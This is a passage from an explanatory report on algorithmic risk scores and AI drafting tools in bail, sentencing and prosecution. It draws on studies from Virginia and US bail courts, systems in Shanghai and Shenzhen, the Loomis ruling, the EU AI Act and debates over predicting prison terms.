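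Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing the change in sentences for people eligible for a score with the change for people who were not. Total incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same, because longer sentences for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges identify the riskiest people. In the later journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) also report no detectable gain in public safety.

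Age explains part of this result. Young people get high scores because they reoffend more often, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After courts began using the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. A judge who keeps a 19-year-old with a high score out of prison may have judged the risk correctly and still decided that prison would be wrong, so not every such override is a failed prediction.

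Other overrides are harder to defend. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores affected racial disparities statewide, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. In the courts where the scores had the most influence, the racial gap in sentences widened, partly because Black defendants had higher scores. Judges were also more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. An audit of the tool alone would miss this difference in leniency, because it arises after the tool has assigned the scores.

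Virginia designed the scores for sex offenders to allow longer sentences for high-risk people, but the scores unexpectedly shortened sentences on average. Many judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends hurts a judge more than imprisoning someone who wouldn't have. A low score may therefore have given judges political cover to be lenient. It could do this without changing a judge's own estimate of the risk.

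Over time, Virginia's judges seemed to use the scores less. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign of *automation bias* (relying too heavily on automated advice) in the studies they review, although lawyers often worry about it. Those studies cover only a few tools, most of them American. A number on a form is also easier to ignore than several pages of fluent reasoning from a language model.

### Which judges improve on the tool?

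Bail is a better test of overrides than sentencing because bail judges have fewer other goals. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where the law required bail judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, as in the contraction method. Suppose a judge and the tool would each release 80 of 100 people, but the judge detains five people the tool would release and releases five others. If 10 percent of the first five and 40 percent of the second five would miss court or be arrested again when released, the judge's choices add 1.5 cases of misconduct on average. The judge can only do better than the tool by knowing something that isn't in the tool's data, such as a threat against a witness.

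Nine in ten judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and the rest did better. The overrides by judges who did worse raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The best judges treated the facts in the tool's data much like the other judges did, but they used other information differently. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, while the weaker judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they detained more low-risk people. The best judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

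According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the sample included 62 judges, so the best tenth is only about six people, and their habits are suggestive evidence at most. Angelova and colleagues also had to estimate what detained people would have done if released, using the same kind of extrapolation as Arnold and colleagues' New York study.

These findings seem to contradict the Dane County trial, where the judge did better than the PSA. The studies covered different courts and tools, and they also made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with the PSA's actual recommendations, so a harsh cut-off counted against the PSA. Angelova and colleagues moved the tool's cut-off to match each judge's release rate, so only its ranking of people mattered. A tool can rank people better than a judge and still make worse recommendations if someone sets its cut-off too low.

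### Predictions that nobody used

Officials can also ignore predictions. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave software that predicts prison terms to public defenders, the lawyers who represent people who can't afford one. The defenders had said they were very interested, and in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so rarely that the researchers couldn't measure whether it affected sentences.

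Interviews and a prediction quiz suggested several reasons. The defenders were reluctant to change how they worked and doubted that the software would help much. Some distrusted the algorithm, even when it was more accurate, because it lacked information they had. The software's design also raised ethical questions that reduced trust. The concern about missing information is understandable, but most of the bail judges also had extra information, and it didn't improve their overrides.

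Pennsylvania's sentencing commission removed the most controversial parts of its sentencing tool, including the display of risk scores, after years of criticism at public hearings. The remaining version encourages judges to order an extra report on low-risk and high-risk defendants. According to a Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges interviewed for the paper most often said that the tool wasn't helpful, and none wanted to change how they ordered reports.

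### What an explanation could add

Neither the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, nor the study of Virginia's sentencing policy compared a score alone with the same score plus an explanation. The Dane County printout came close to an explanation because it listed the age and criminal history behind the PSA's scores. Judges made about as many errors with the printout as without it. But every judge who saw the scores also saw that information, so the trial can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of the scores.

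Early laboratory experiments also focused on the effect of advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted reoffending with or without an algorithm's recommendation. People who saw the recommendation predicted more accurately, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. The recommendation lowered false positive rates for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on predictions for high-risk defendants differed between the two groups. In another experiment from the same year, people changed their prediction in only 7 percent of cases after seeing the algorithm's.

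An explanation could reveal mistakes in a record and also help a judge avoid counting the same fact twice. For example, a judge who reads about a missed court date in the file may hold it against the defendant even though the risk score already includes it. With a list of the score's inputs, the judge could concentrate on information the score leaves out, which is roughly what the best judges in Angelova and colleagues' study seem to have done.

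The danger is that an explanation makes people accept predictions more readily whether or not they are right. Their decisions could then improve overall even as they get worse at catching the model's errors. In this invented experiment, a model is right in 80 of 100 cases:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 56 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
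| **Correct decisions** | **66** | **76** |

The defendants in the second row, who most need a judge to check the model, are much worse off with the explanation. A researcher who reported only the last row would miss this and call the explanation a success.

A useful trial would therefore include some predictions the researchers know are wrong, and report how often people reject them. It could also pair some predictions with explanations that don't reflect how the model works. If these raised acceptance as much as faithful explanations did, people would be responding to how reasonable an explanation sounds, and judges would gain confidence without being better informed about the model.

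### Prosecutors in Shanghai

In China, predictions can influence a case before it reaches a judge. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System* (Guo and Yang, 2025) describes risk scores for deciding whether to hold a suspect before trial. The version in Yuncheng, Shanxi province, uses 60 variables about the crime, the suspect's behaviour afterwards, and the suspect's physical and mental condition. Chinese prosecutors also recommend a sentence to the court, and some use software to choose it. In February 2025, Global Times reported in *DeepSeek empowers judicial administration system* that prosecutors in a district of Tianjin had installed a DeepSeek language model that suggests ranges for sentences and fines in dangerous driving cases.

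The best-known of these systems is Shanghai's "206", which prosecutors and judges use. Wu and Lin, in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, explain that it was trained on past verdicts and uses more than 50 variables, including a suspect's work history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect. It then finds similar cases and recommends a sentence. Using data from Shanghai's prosecutors, they found that judges accepted 75.8 percent of sentencing recommendations made with the system's support and 65.6 percent of those made without it. Cases with AI support also took 23 percent less time.

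Wu and Lin don't explain in this account how they compared the two groups, so the figures may not show the system's effect. Prosecutors might use it more often in simple cases, for example. Suppose judges accept 80 percent of recommendations in simple cases and 50 percent in difficult ones, whether or not the prosecutor used the system. If 86 percent of the AI-supported cases and 52 percent of the others were simple, the acceptance rates would be exactly 75.8 and 65.6 percent. Having more simple cases could also explain why the AI-supported group went faster.

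Even if the system did raise acceptance, the sentences wouldn't necessarily be fairer, because a judge who consults the same software as the prosecutor will tend to agree with the prosecutor more often, including when the software is wrong. Wu and Lin's fieldwork suggests that prosecutors find it very hard to depart from a recommendation once they have seen it, an effect called *anchoring*. In Virginia, by contrast, judges often ignored the scores.

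Prosecutors can also use the predictions in plea talks. Wu and Lin report that 87 percent of Chinese criminal cases now involve leniency in return for a guilty plea. A prosecutor may show the suspect a predicted sentence of three to five years and offer to recommend the lower end for a guilty plea. The suspect must decide whether to believe the prediction, usually without any way to check it, because defence lawyers have no access to the system.

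This could also make the system look more accurate than it is. If the suspect accepts the offer and the court imposes three years, the sentence falls within the predicted range. But nobody knows what sentence the court would have given if the suspect hadn't seen the prediction.

### Judges in Shenzhen

Wu and Lin suggest that judges should form an initial opinion before they consult an AI system, which would protect them from anchoring. Shenzhen's courts already work in this order when they use a language model to write judgments. 第一财经 interviewed Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong who spoke to about twenty of the city's judges and developers in 2024. Liu describes three steps:

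1. The judge reaches a preliminary decision.
2. The language model drafts reasons for that decision.
3. The judge revises the draft and completes the judgment.

The system can also summarise the facts, identify the points in dispute and suggest questions for the hearing. It started with civil and commercial cases in June 2024 and now also covers criminal cases. It has assisted in more than 600,000 cases, and 23 courts are testing it on a national platform before a wider rollout.

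The court credits the system with a large increase in output. Zheng, in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, reports that judges in the city handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before. But other changes could account for part of the increase, because the figures compare two years rather than judges with and without the system. The comparison also doesn't measure the quality of the judgments. According to Liu, most judges came to like the system after trying it, although some found it of little use for very simple or very complex cases.

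When a model drafts reasons in this way, it receives a conclusion and writes an argument for it rather than explaining a prediction, much as Ye and colleagues' network wrote a court view for whatever charge they gave it, including a false one. A well-written draft is therefore not evidence that the decision is right, because the model might have written an equally good draft for the opposite decision.

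Liu worries most about what he and other researchers call an "echo of bias". The draft gives the judge selected information and a well-structured argument for their first view, which may reinforce any mistake or prejudice in it. Judges may also lose a chance to correct themselves, because writing out the reasons for a decision sometimes reveals that they are unsound. This effect could grow stronger as the model gets better at drafting. Liu stresses that there isn't yet enough evidence to confirm it, and thinks that using AI in courts carries small risks and large benefits overall.

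Shenzhen's procedure has judges decide before they see the model's answer, which may keep them from anchoring on it, but reading the model's output afterwards may remove their doubts about their decision. It might help if the model drafted reasons for both outcomes or listed the strongest objections to the judge's preliminary decision. Judges would then have more to read, which would use up some of the time the system is supposed to save.

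Researchers could test Liu's worry by randomly choosing which judges get a draft and recording how often each group changes its preliminary decision. The trial would have to be large. Suppose judges who write their own reasons change their minds in 2 percent of cases, and a draft cuts this to 1 percent. With 1,000 cases in each group, researchers would expect 20 changes against 10, a difference that is hard to distinguish from chance. But over 600,000 cases, the same effect would leave in place 6,000 decisions that judges would otherwise have changed.

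## Does an explanation let a defendant contest the decision?

Predictions and AI drafts affect the defendant as well as the judge, and the defendant usually sees much less of how they work. In a courtroom, an "explanation" can mean what caused the model's output, the legal reason for the decision, or a ground for challenging it. Researchers often present model explanations as the remedy for the defendant's limited view, but these usually give only the cause of the output.

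### From a weight to an objection

Suppose a court is sentencing Nina for burglary. A model predicts a 62 percent chance that she will face a new charge within two years. The attached explanation lists "time since last offence" as the input with the largest weight, 0.3. The judge sends her to prison instead of giving her probation.

If the weight is faithful, it describes part of the cause of the 62 percent. The judge still owes Nina a legal reason, such as, "You committed this burglary five months after a court gave you probation for another one, so I don't believe that probation would protect the public." This reason connects a fact about Nina to a purpose of sentencing that the law recognises, which the weight does not do. No statute sets the proper weight for the time since an offence, so neither 0.3 nor 0.2 can be called lawful or unlawful.

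A *ground for challenge* is a fact that would undermine the decision if Nina proved it. Perhaps the earlier burglary was five years ago and a clerk typed the wrong date, or nobody has tested the model on women. The weight helps her a little with the date, because she can use it to decide which entry to check first, but it doesn't help her find out whether the model was tested on women.

A judge can also give a sound reason for a decision that had a bad cause. Suppose Nina's score was high mainly because of her postcode, and the score helped persuade the judge to send her to prison. If the judgment mentions only her criminal record, Nina may never learn that there was anything to object to.

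### What else a challenge needs

Suppose Nina does suspect that the date is wrong. To get a different sentence, she needs several things that the explanation doesn't provide:

- *The inputs.* She can confirm the mistake only if she sees the date that the model used.
- *Access to the model.* With the correct date, her risk might fall to 35 percent or only to 61. The weight of 0.3 can't tell her which, so somebody has to run the model again. Otherwise the prosecutor can say that the mistake made no difference.
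- *Error rates for similar people.* Suppose 60 percent of all the people whom the model flags go on to face a new charge, but only 10 of the 25 young women it flagged in testing did. That 40 percent sounds like a strong argument, but with so few people the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent. Nina would need a larger test, which she can't run herself.
- *Time and expert help.* Her lawyer has to find the problem before the sentencing hearing, and probably can't interpret the test results alone.
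- *A person who must answer.* If her lawyer asks why the model counts dismissed charges, somebody who knows has to reply, and a court has to decide whether the reply is good enough.

With a public score sheet like the Public Safety Assessment's, the defence doesn't need to have the tool rerun, but it still depends on others for the error rates and the answers entered on the sheet.

### The Loomis case

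The best-known American ruling on these questions is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent.

The report prepared for Loomis's sentencing gave COMPAS scores for three kinds of risk, all of them high. It also included a warning that such scores were not meant to determine whether a person goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, but the prosecutor cited them anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed sentences totaling eleven years, six of them in confinement.

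Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures. Its maker, then called Northpointe, treated the formula as a trade secret, so he couldn't check the score's accuracy. He also objected that the score described a group rather than him as an individual, and that it took gender into account. On accuracy, he relied on a 1977 case in which a Florida judge had based a death sentence partly on a report that the defence never saw in full. The US Supreme Court overturned the sentence because the defendant had "no opportunity to deny or explain" the information.

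The Wisconsin court found the comparison imperfect. Loomis saw the same scores as the judge, along with 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times police had arrested him (12). He could correct a wrong answer or argue that other facts made the score misleading. But he had only some of the inputs and could not rerun the model. If he had corrected the number of arrests, neither he nor the judge could have worked out whether his score would change.

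The secrecy also made it hard to argue about gender. Loomis contended that COMPAS counted gender as a risk factor, while the state said that COMPAS only compared men with other men and women with other women. The court never established who was right. It accepted the use of gender because this made the predictions more accurate, and it found no proof that the judge had relied on gender in sentencing.

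No justice dissented from the decision to uphold the sentence. Under the ruling, judges may consider COMPAS, but they may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Nor can it be the deciding factor in whether a person could live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and every report with a COMPAS score must carry these warnings:

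- The maker has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, and nobody has completed a study to check it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools also need constant monitoring as populations change.
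- The maker designed COMPAS for corrections officials, who decide on treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The warnings may make a judge more cautious, but they do little to help a defendant contest the score. Loomis, for example, already knew that the formula was secret. The limits on using the score are also hard to apply, because a judge may consider it when assessing whether a person would be safe under supervision but not when deciding on prison, which is often the alternative.

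The requirement for independent reasons is also weaker than it sounds. The trial judge later explained that the scores had reinforced what Loomis's history already suggested. But according to the ruling, COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, so the scores and the history were partly the same evidence, and a mistake in his record could have affected both.

Loomis also had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge had relied on something improper. After the sentencing, the judge said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. Such a statement may be sincere and still be wrong. Even in the Dane County trial, nobody could tell from a single case whether the score had changed the decision. If judges wrote down a provisional sentence before opening the COMPAS report, it could at least be compared with the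 final one. Loomis's lawyer conceded, however, that there would have been no challenge to the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

Two justices wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, a distinction that only the judge can observe. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would give an appeal court more to review. She also wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. Northpointe had asked to file a brief, but the court refused. An expert for Loomis had testified that judges didn't know which population COMPAS compared him with, but this was at a hearing after the sentencing.

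The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, which left the question to other courts. That year, in *State v. Walls*, a Kansas appeals court held that a judge had violated a defendant's right to due process by refusing to let him see the full results of another risk tool, because he couldn't otherwise challenge the information in them. In 2018, Iowa's supreme court declined to rule on due-process objections to a risk tool because the defendants hadn't raised them at sentencing. Early access therefore matters, because a defence lawyer who learns how a tool works only after the hearing may have lost the chance to object.

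### What European law forbids and regulates

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and classes others as high-risk. One ban covers AI that relies solely on profiling (the automated analysis of personal data to evaluate someone) or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban doesn't apply to tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts about a crime.

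In the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* guidance examples, police may use a reoffending score when they process young suspects they have already detained, and probation officers, prisons and criminal courts may also use such scores. All of these uses are high-risk, but none is banned, because each person has a conviction or is in custody on suspicion of a crime. A future-charge model like Newark's would therefore probably be high-risk rather than illegal if police used it on people they had just booked. But the verifiable facts concern the alleged crime that led to the booking, and they don't make a prediction about a future charge more accurate.

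Software that predicts where crime will happen without linking the predictions to individuals generally falls outside the high-risk category for predicting offending. A system like PredPol could therefore avoid these duties even though it may create feedback loops.

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* guidance classes a court tool as high-risk if it analyses the facts of a case, finds the relevant law and suggests how it applies. A charge classifier used by a judge fits this description. Tools that draft a judgment's reasoning are also high-risk, so Shenzhen's system would probably qualify if a European court used it, even though the judges there decide first. A tool that only checks a finished draft for factual questions the judge overlooked can be exempt.

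High-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Most of these duties fall on the *provider*, which develops the system, and some on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

An older law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, covers how police and other criminal justice authorities handle personal data. Its Article 11 bans decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. National or EU law can make exceptions, but it must provide safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention.

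The word "solely" means the rule may not apply when a judge glances at a score and signs the order it suggests, because a human has formally made the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice took a stricter view of a similar rule in general data protection law, holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Courts might extend this reasoning to risk scores, but a defendant would still have to show how strongly the judge drew on the score, which Loomis couldn't do.

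### The right to an explanation

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people can demand an explanation when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the part of the Act that covers police and court tools. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

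For Nina, an adequate explanation might be: "The judge considered a risk score when deciding whether to grant probation. The main elements of the decision were the seriousness of the burglary, your record and the score." This is closer to a legal reason than to an explanation of what produced the 62 percent. Article 86 doesn't mention the model's inputs or its error rates, and it doesn't entitle her to a rerun with the correct date. National or EU law can also restrict the right. A judge who says the sentence would have been the same without the score, as in the Loomis case, could argue that the decision wasn't made "on the basis of the output".

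In July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed much of the Act. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the amended timetable, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the later deadline for older systems:

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime from profiling alone | From 2 February 2025 |
| Article 86 (right to an explanation) | From 2 August 2026 |
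| High-risk classification and duties for the tools in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| Compliance of existing systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

The right in Article 86 concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the tools in Annex III as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A court could therefore decide that Article 86 has no practical effect before then, even though the amendment neither changed its wording nor explicitly postponed it. A defendant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. The first reading seems more likely to prevail, though the text allows both.

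Even if the right to an explanation already applies, people may not know that they can use it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform the people affected. That duty now starts in December 2027. Until then, a defendant might have to ask for an explanation without having been told that a system was used.

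Public bodies can do some of the checking instead. Under Article 77, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents about high-risk systems through the regulators that supervise those systems. An equality body might be able to test whether a tool treats women differently, which Nina couldn't do with only her own file. The result wouldn't change her sentence by itself, but it could give her lawyer evidence for an appeal.

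### Who answers for the decision?

European and American rules both rely heavily on a human decision-maker. China's Supreme People's Court makes this principle explicit in its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Under the *Opinions*, AI may not replace the judge, however advanced the technology becomes. Its output is for reference only, users may decline its help at any time, and the person who decides bears the final responsibility.

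The Opinions also require AI systems to be explainable, testable and verifiable for the bodies responsible for reviewing them, but give defendants no right to see a prediction or have a system tested. The Opinions apply only to the courts, although Chinese prosecutors also use predictions. According to the University of Oxford's AI Justice Atlas, China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings, but general rules on criminal procedure and data protection apply.

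Making the judge responsible has real advantages. It gives the defence somebody to persuade, and that person can take account of facts outside the data, such as a new job. But it also affects which mistakes a judge will risk. Consider a bail judge who sees a risk score:

| Score | Decision | What goes wrong | Who gets the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Detain | The person would have stayed out of trouble | Probably nobody, because nobody finds out |
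| Low | Detain | The person would have stayed out of trouble | Probably nobody, though the defence can cite the score |
| Low | Release | The person commits a crime | The judge, who can point to the score |
| High | Release | The person commits a crime | The judge, with the score as evidence against the decision |

Releasing someone with a high score is the riskiest choice for a judge's reputation. A judge who mainly wanted to avoid blame would follow every high score, including the wrong ones. Many judges clearly don't do this, since they often depart from scores, but the incentive works against the independent check that the rule is supposed to provide.

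China's Opinions could add to this pressure. They guarantee that judges remain free to decide, but they also encourage courts to develop software that warns when a judgment deviates from the usual pattern. Such a warning could catch an arbitrary sentence, but it could also make a judge reluctant to depart from past practice when a case deserves it, especially if court managers see the warnings. The judge would then have a strong reason to agree with the software while remaining fully responsible for the decision.

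The judge may also be unable to answer the defendant's question. In the Loomis case, the judge could give reasons for the sentence but could not explain how COMPAS had produced the score. Northpointe could have explained it, but it was not a party to the case and had no duty to answer Loomis.

Dividing responsibility by what each party controls would make more sense. The maker would be responsible for the formula and the test results, the agency that chose the tool for its suitability and the accuracy of the records, and the judge for how much the score counted. A defendant like Nina could then report the wrong date to the agency and ask it to rerun the tool before the hearing, instead of asking the judge to guess what difference the error made.

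### What the public can check

A defendant can get error rates only if someone has measured and published them. In Britain, this is uncommon even outside the criminal courts. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review commissioned by the Nuffield Foundation, identified 45 AI tools in use or development in the civil, family and administrative justice systems. Only seven had any publicly available evaluation, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns*.

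The evaluations mostly covered the people who operate the tools, and relied on their own reports of time saved and satisfaction. Sargeant found no UK study of the effects on people whose cases were triaged, advised on or decided with the help of AI. No evaluation of a deployed tool tested whether human oversight works in practice, although policy and judicial guidance treat it as the main safeguard. This gap is serious because officials could use a tool more cautiously or more carelessly than its designers expect.

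The review excludes criminal justice as a main subject, partly because there is already more research on policing and sentencing, so its figures can't show how many criminal justice tools lack an evaluation. But Sargeant expects the underlying problems to apply in criminal justice too, including rapid adoption, internal evaluation and reliance on commercial general-purpose models. Outsiders can test how such a model behaves but can't inspect its weights and training data. Even an expert with plenty of time might not be able to tell why it produced a particular output.

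Individual judges can help by disclosing how they use AI. In September 2025, a British tax judge stated in a published decision that Microsoft's Copilot had summarised the parties' documents and that the judge had personally made all the evaluative judgments. The parties could then compare what the summaries covered with the documents they had submitted and look for omissions. Scotland's courts service went further, stating in its 2025 policy that it was neither using nor considering AI for any form of judicial decision-making.

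In March 2026, the Council on Criminal Justice, a US policy organisation, released a framework to help agencies decide whether and how to buy and use AI. Its *Critical Case Studies* (2026) applies the framework to software that writes police reports, general-purpose AI for public defenders, and tools that classify people in state prisons. In each case study, agencies work through questions about a tool's purpose, its data, the people it affects and the capacity to oversee it. This could prompt an agency to ask for test results before signing a contract, when a vendor has more reason to provide them than after a defendant complains. But the case studies use hypothetical situations and don't rate any product, so a defendant would still need evidence about the tool used in their case.

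## Should such systems be used in charging and sentencing at all?

Rights to see or question a prediction matter only if courts and prosecutors use predictions. After a 2019 conference paper on predicting prison terms, researchers began to dispute publicly whether courts and prosecutors should use them.

### A dispute over predicting prison terms

*Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2019) predicts a separate prison term for each charge, because a single total doesn't show how much time is for each offence. In one of the paper's cases, a defendant called Cui got into a conflict in a bar and later bit a police officer at the station. The court gave Cui 12 months for creating disturbances and 12 months for obstructing public affairs.

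The model reads the case description together with one charge. An LSTM turns each word into a list of numbers, and a gate multiplies each number by a value between 0 and 1:

g = sigmoid(W[h; c] + b)

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the word, c is the list that represents the charge, and W and b are learned in training. For the charge of obstructing public affairs, the gate could keep most of the information about the bite and suppress the quarrel in the bar. Three rounds of LSTM and gate worked best. A convolutional network then converts the result into a term in months. The program calculates the total by averaging the longest single term and the sum of all the terms, with a cap of 240 months. Cui's two 12-month terms give a total of (12 + 24) / 2 = 18 months.

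Chen and colleagues collected 238,749 cases covering 157 charges. In testing, their model predicted the exact term for a charge 8.9 percent of the time and came within 20 percent of the real term 42.6 percent of the time. For a five-year sentence, within 20 percent means between four and six years. Some errors came from missing facts, such as a recent prior conviction. Chen and colleagues recommended using the model only in a "Review Phase", as an anonymous checker alongside judges who review a colleague's decision.

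Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020), in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, used the paper as a test case for what the field should publish. They noted that it mentioned no ethics review and no contact with the defendants. The data left out first names but kept surnames and places, which could identify someone from a small minority or a sparsely populated area. If a court later overturned a conviction, the dataset would still record the person as guilty. They worried more about the intended use, asking how much weight a judge should give such a prediction and suggesting that algorithms should perhaps have no part in decisions about human freedom.

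Tsarapatsanis and Aletras (2021), in *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text*, defended the research on three grounds:

- *Academic freedom.* They start from a presumption that research may go ahead. Anyone who wants to stop it has to show that harm is probable, since nearly any research could conceivably cause some.
- *Differing norms.* The European Union and Australia protect personal data strictly, but many countries don't. There is also an old argument for open court records, which let the public see how the state uses its power over individuals.
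- *Moralism.* They warn against holding research to ethical standards beyond the law and a few basic norms, such as not harming others.

The reply is strongest on privacy, because the judgments were already public. It is weaker on overturned convictions, because the judgments come from courts at every level and a higher court could still reverse many of them. Both sides mistakenly treat the cases as final decisions of China's Supreme People's Court, which only runs the website that publishes them.

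The reply's argument about harm is also less convincing now. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras called the chance of harmful use by Chinese courts "almost completely theoretical", while admitting that they were not experts on China. Prosecutors in Shanghai now use software that recommends sentences. That doesn't make the 2019 paper responsible for the software, but by their own test a similar paper would need a stronger defence today. In any case, academic freedom protects the right to do and publish research, not a right to have courts use the results, so deployment needs a separate justification.

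### Punishing people for what they did

Suppose two people with identical records, one aged 19 and the other 45, commit a burglary together. A model that predicts future charges gives the 19-year-old a higher risk score because of what other young people did, and the judge adds six months to the 19-year-old's sentence based on that score.

The best reply is that judges already generalise. A judge who gives a longer sentence to someone with five earlier burglaries may also be thinking about what such people tend to do next, without calculating the probability. If the law lets judges consider danger to the public, an estimate from thousands of cases may be better than a hunch.

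This reply justifies some predictions, but not the use of every input. The earlier burglaries are at least things the person did, but a person does not choose to be 19. A court could let the offence set the maximum sentence and use risk only to shorten it, much as Virginia did when it recommended diversion for people with low scores. Nobody would then serve extra time for being young, although the older burglar might still be released earlier for being 45.

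The objection has less force against prison-term prediction and charge classification, which start from what the person did. But these models also rely on similar cases, so they do badly on unusual ones. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone who injures an attacker through excessive self-defence. The law calls for a lighter sentence, and a person can easily understand why, but the training data contains too few such cases for the model to learn this.

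### Repeating past practice

A model trained on past sentences also learns the prejudices in them, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Such a model can still make better decisions than the judges it imitates. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues of New York bail decisions, in which a model trained only to predict what judges would do reduced crime more than the judges did. A likely reason is that the model learned the judges' usual policy and left out much of the random variation around it.

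However, averaging removes only the errors that differ from judge to judge. *A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions* (Williams and Kolter, 2021) analysed 50 judges and found that every one was more likely to assign cash bail to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same estimated chance of missing court. A model that copied these judges would keep that difference, no matter how many judges it learned from.

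Another way to escape past practice is to train a model on what defendants did after release instead of what judges decided. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) reports that bail judges give too much weight to the current charge and too little to the earlier record. A model trained on missed court dates need not repeat that mistake. But this approach works only if a later event can show whether the decision was right. No later event can show that 14 months was the correct sentence for embezzlement, so a model that predicts prison terms can learn only from the sentences judges gave. The objection is therefore much harder to answer for prison terms than for bail.

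### Judges who also make law

In common law countries such as England and the United States, a judge who decides a new kind of case creates a rule for later ones. Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (2024), argue that making such rules requires moral and political judgment about a changing society, while a model trained on old judgments reflects the views of the past. They add that many separate judges can check one another. If one system replaced them, a bad rule could spread before anyone had time to challenge it, and the people running the system would feel its effects less than a trial judge does.

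Some of their premises are out of date. They submitted the article in January 2023 and wrote that legal models could not give reasons for their decisions. Language models now write reasons at length, and judges in Shenzhen use such drafts, but fluent reasons may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Other parts of the argument don't depend on what models can do. A perfect model would still concentrate power, and the public would still need somebody to hold accountable.

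One reply is that most sentencing decisions create no new law. Valvoda and colleagues describe a proposal in which software would decide cases in the lower courts, while experienced human judges would hear appeals and continue to develop the law. In civil law countries such as China, past judgments aren't binding.

But trial judges and prosecutors also change legal practice. Judges might begin to give shorter sentences to single parents of small children. If software kept recommending the old sentence, each of these parents would be left to appeal, and many would lack the money or the time. Prosecutors sometimes stop charging people for a minor offence, and those cases never enter a charge classifier's training data.

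Valvoda and colleagues compare refusing to use such systems at all to withholding new medical treatments from patients, because the systems could make legal help cheaper and more widely available. They would prefer that lawyers use them, not judges, because a lawyer's argument still has to persuade a judge, and competing law firms are unlikely to all depend on the same tool.

### Knowing one person's future

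Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2023), in *Promises and pitfalls of AI for legal applications*, argue that predictions about individuals have a built-in limit. They cite a competition in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict how children's lives would turn out, using more than 10,000 facts about each of over 4,000 families. The best model did only slightly better than a simple regression that used four facts. They also point out that a risk score can't account for a defendant's private decision never to offend again.

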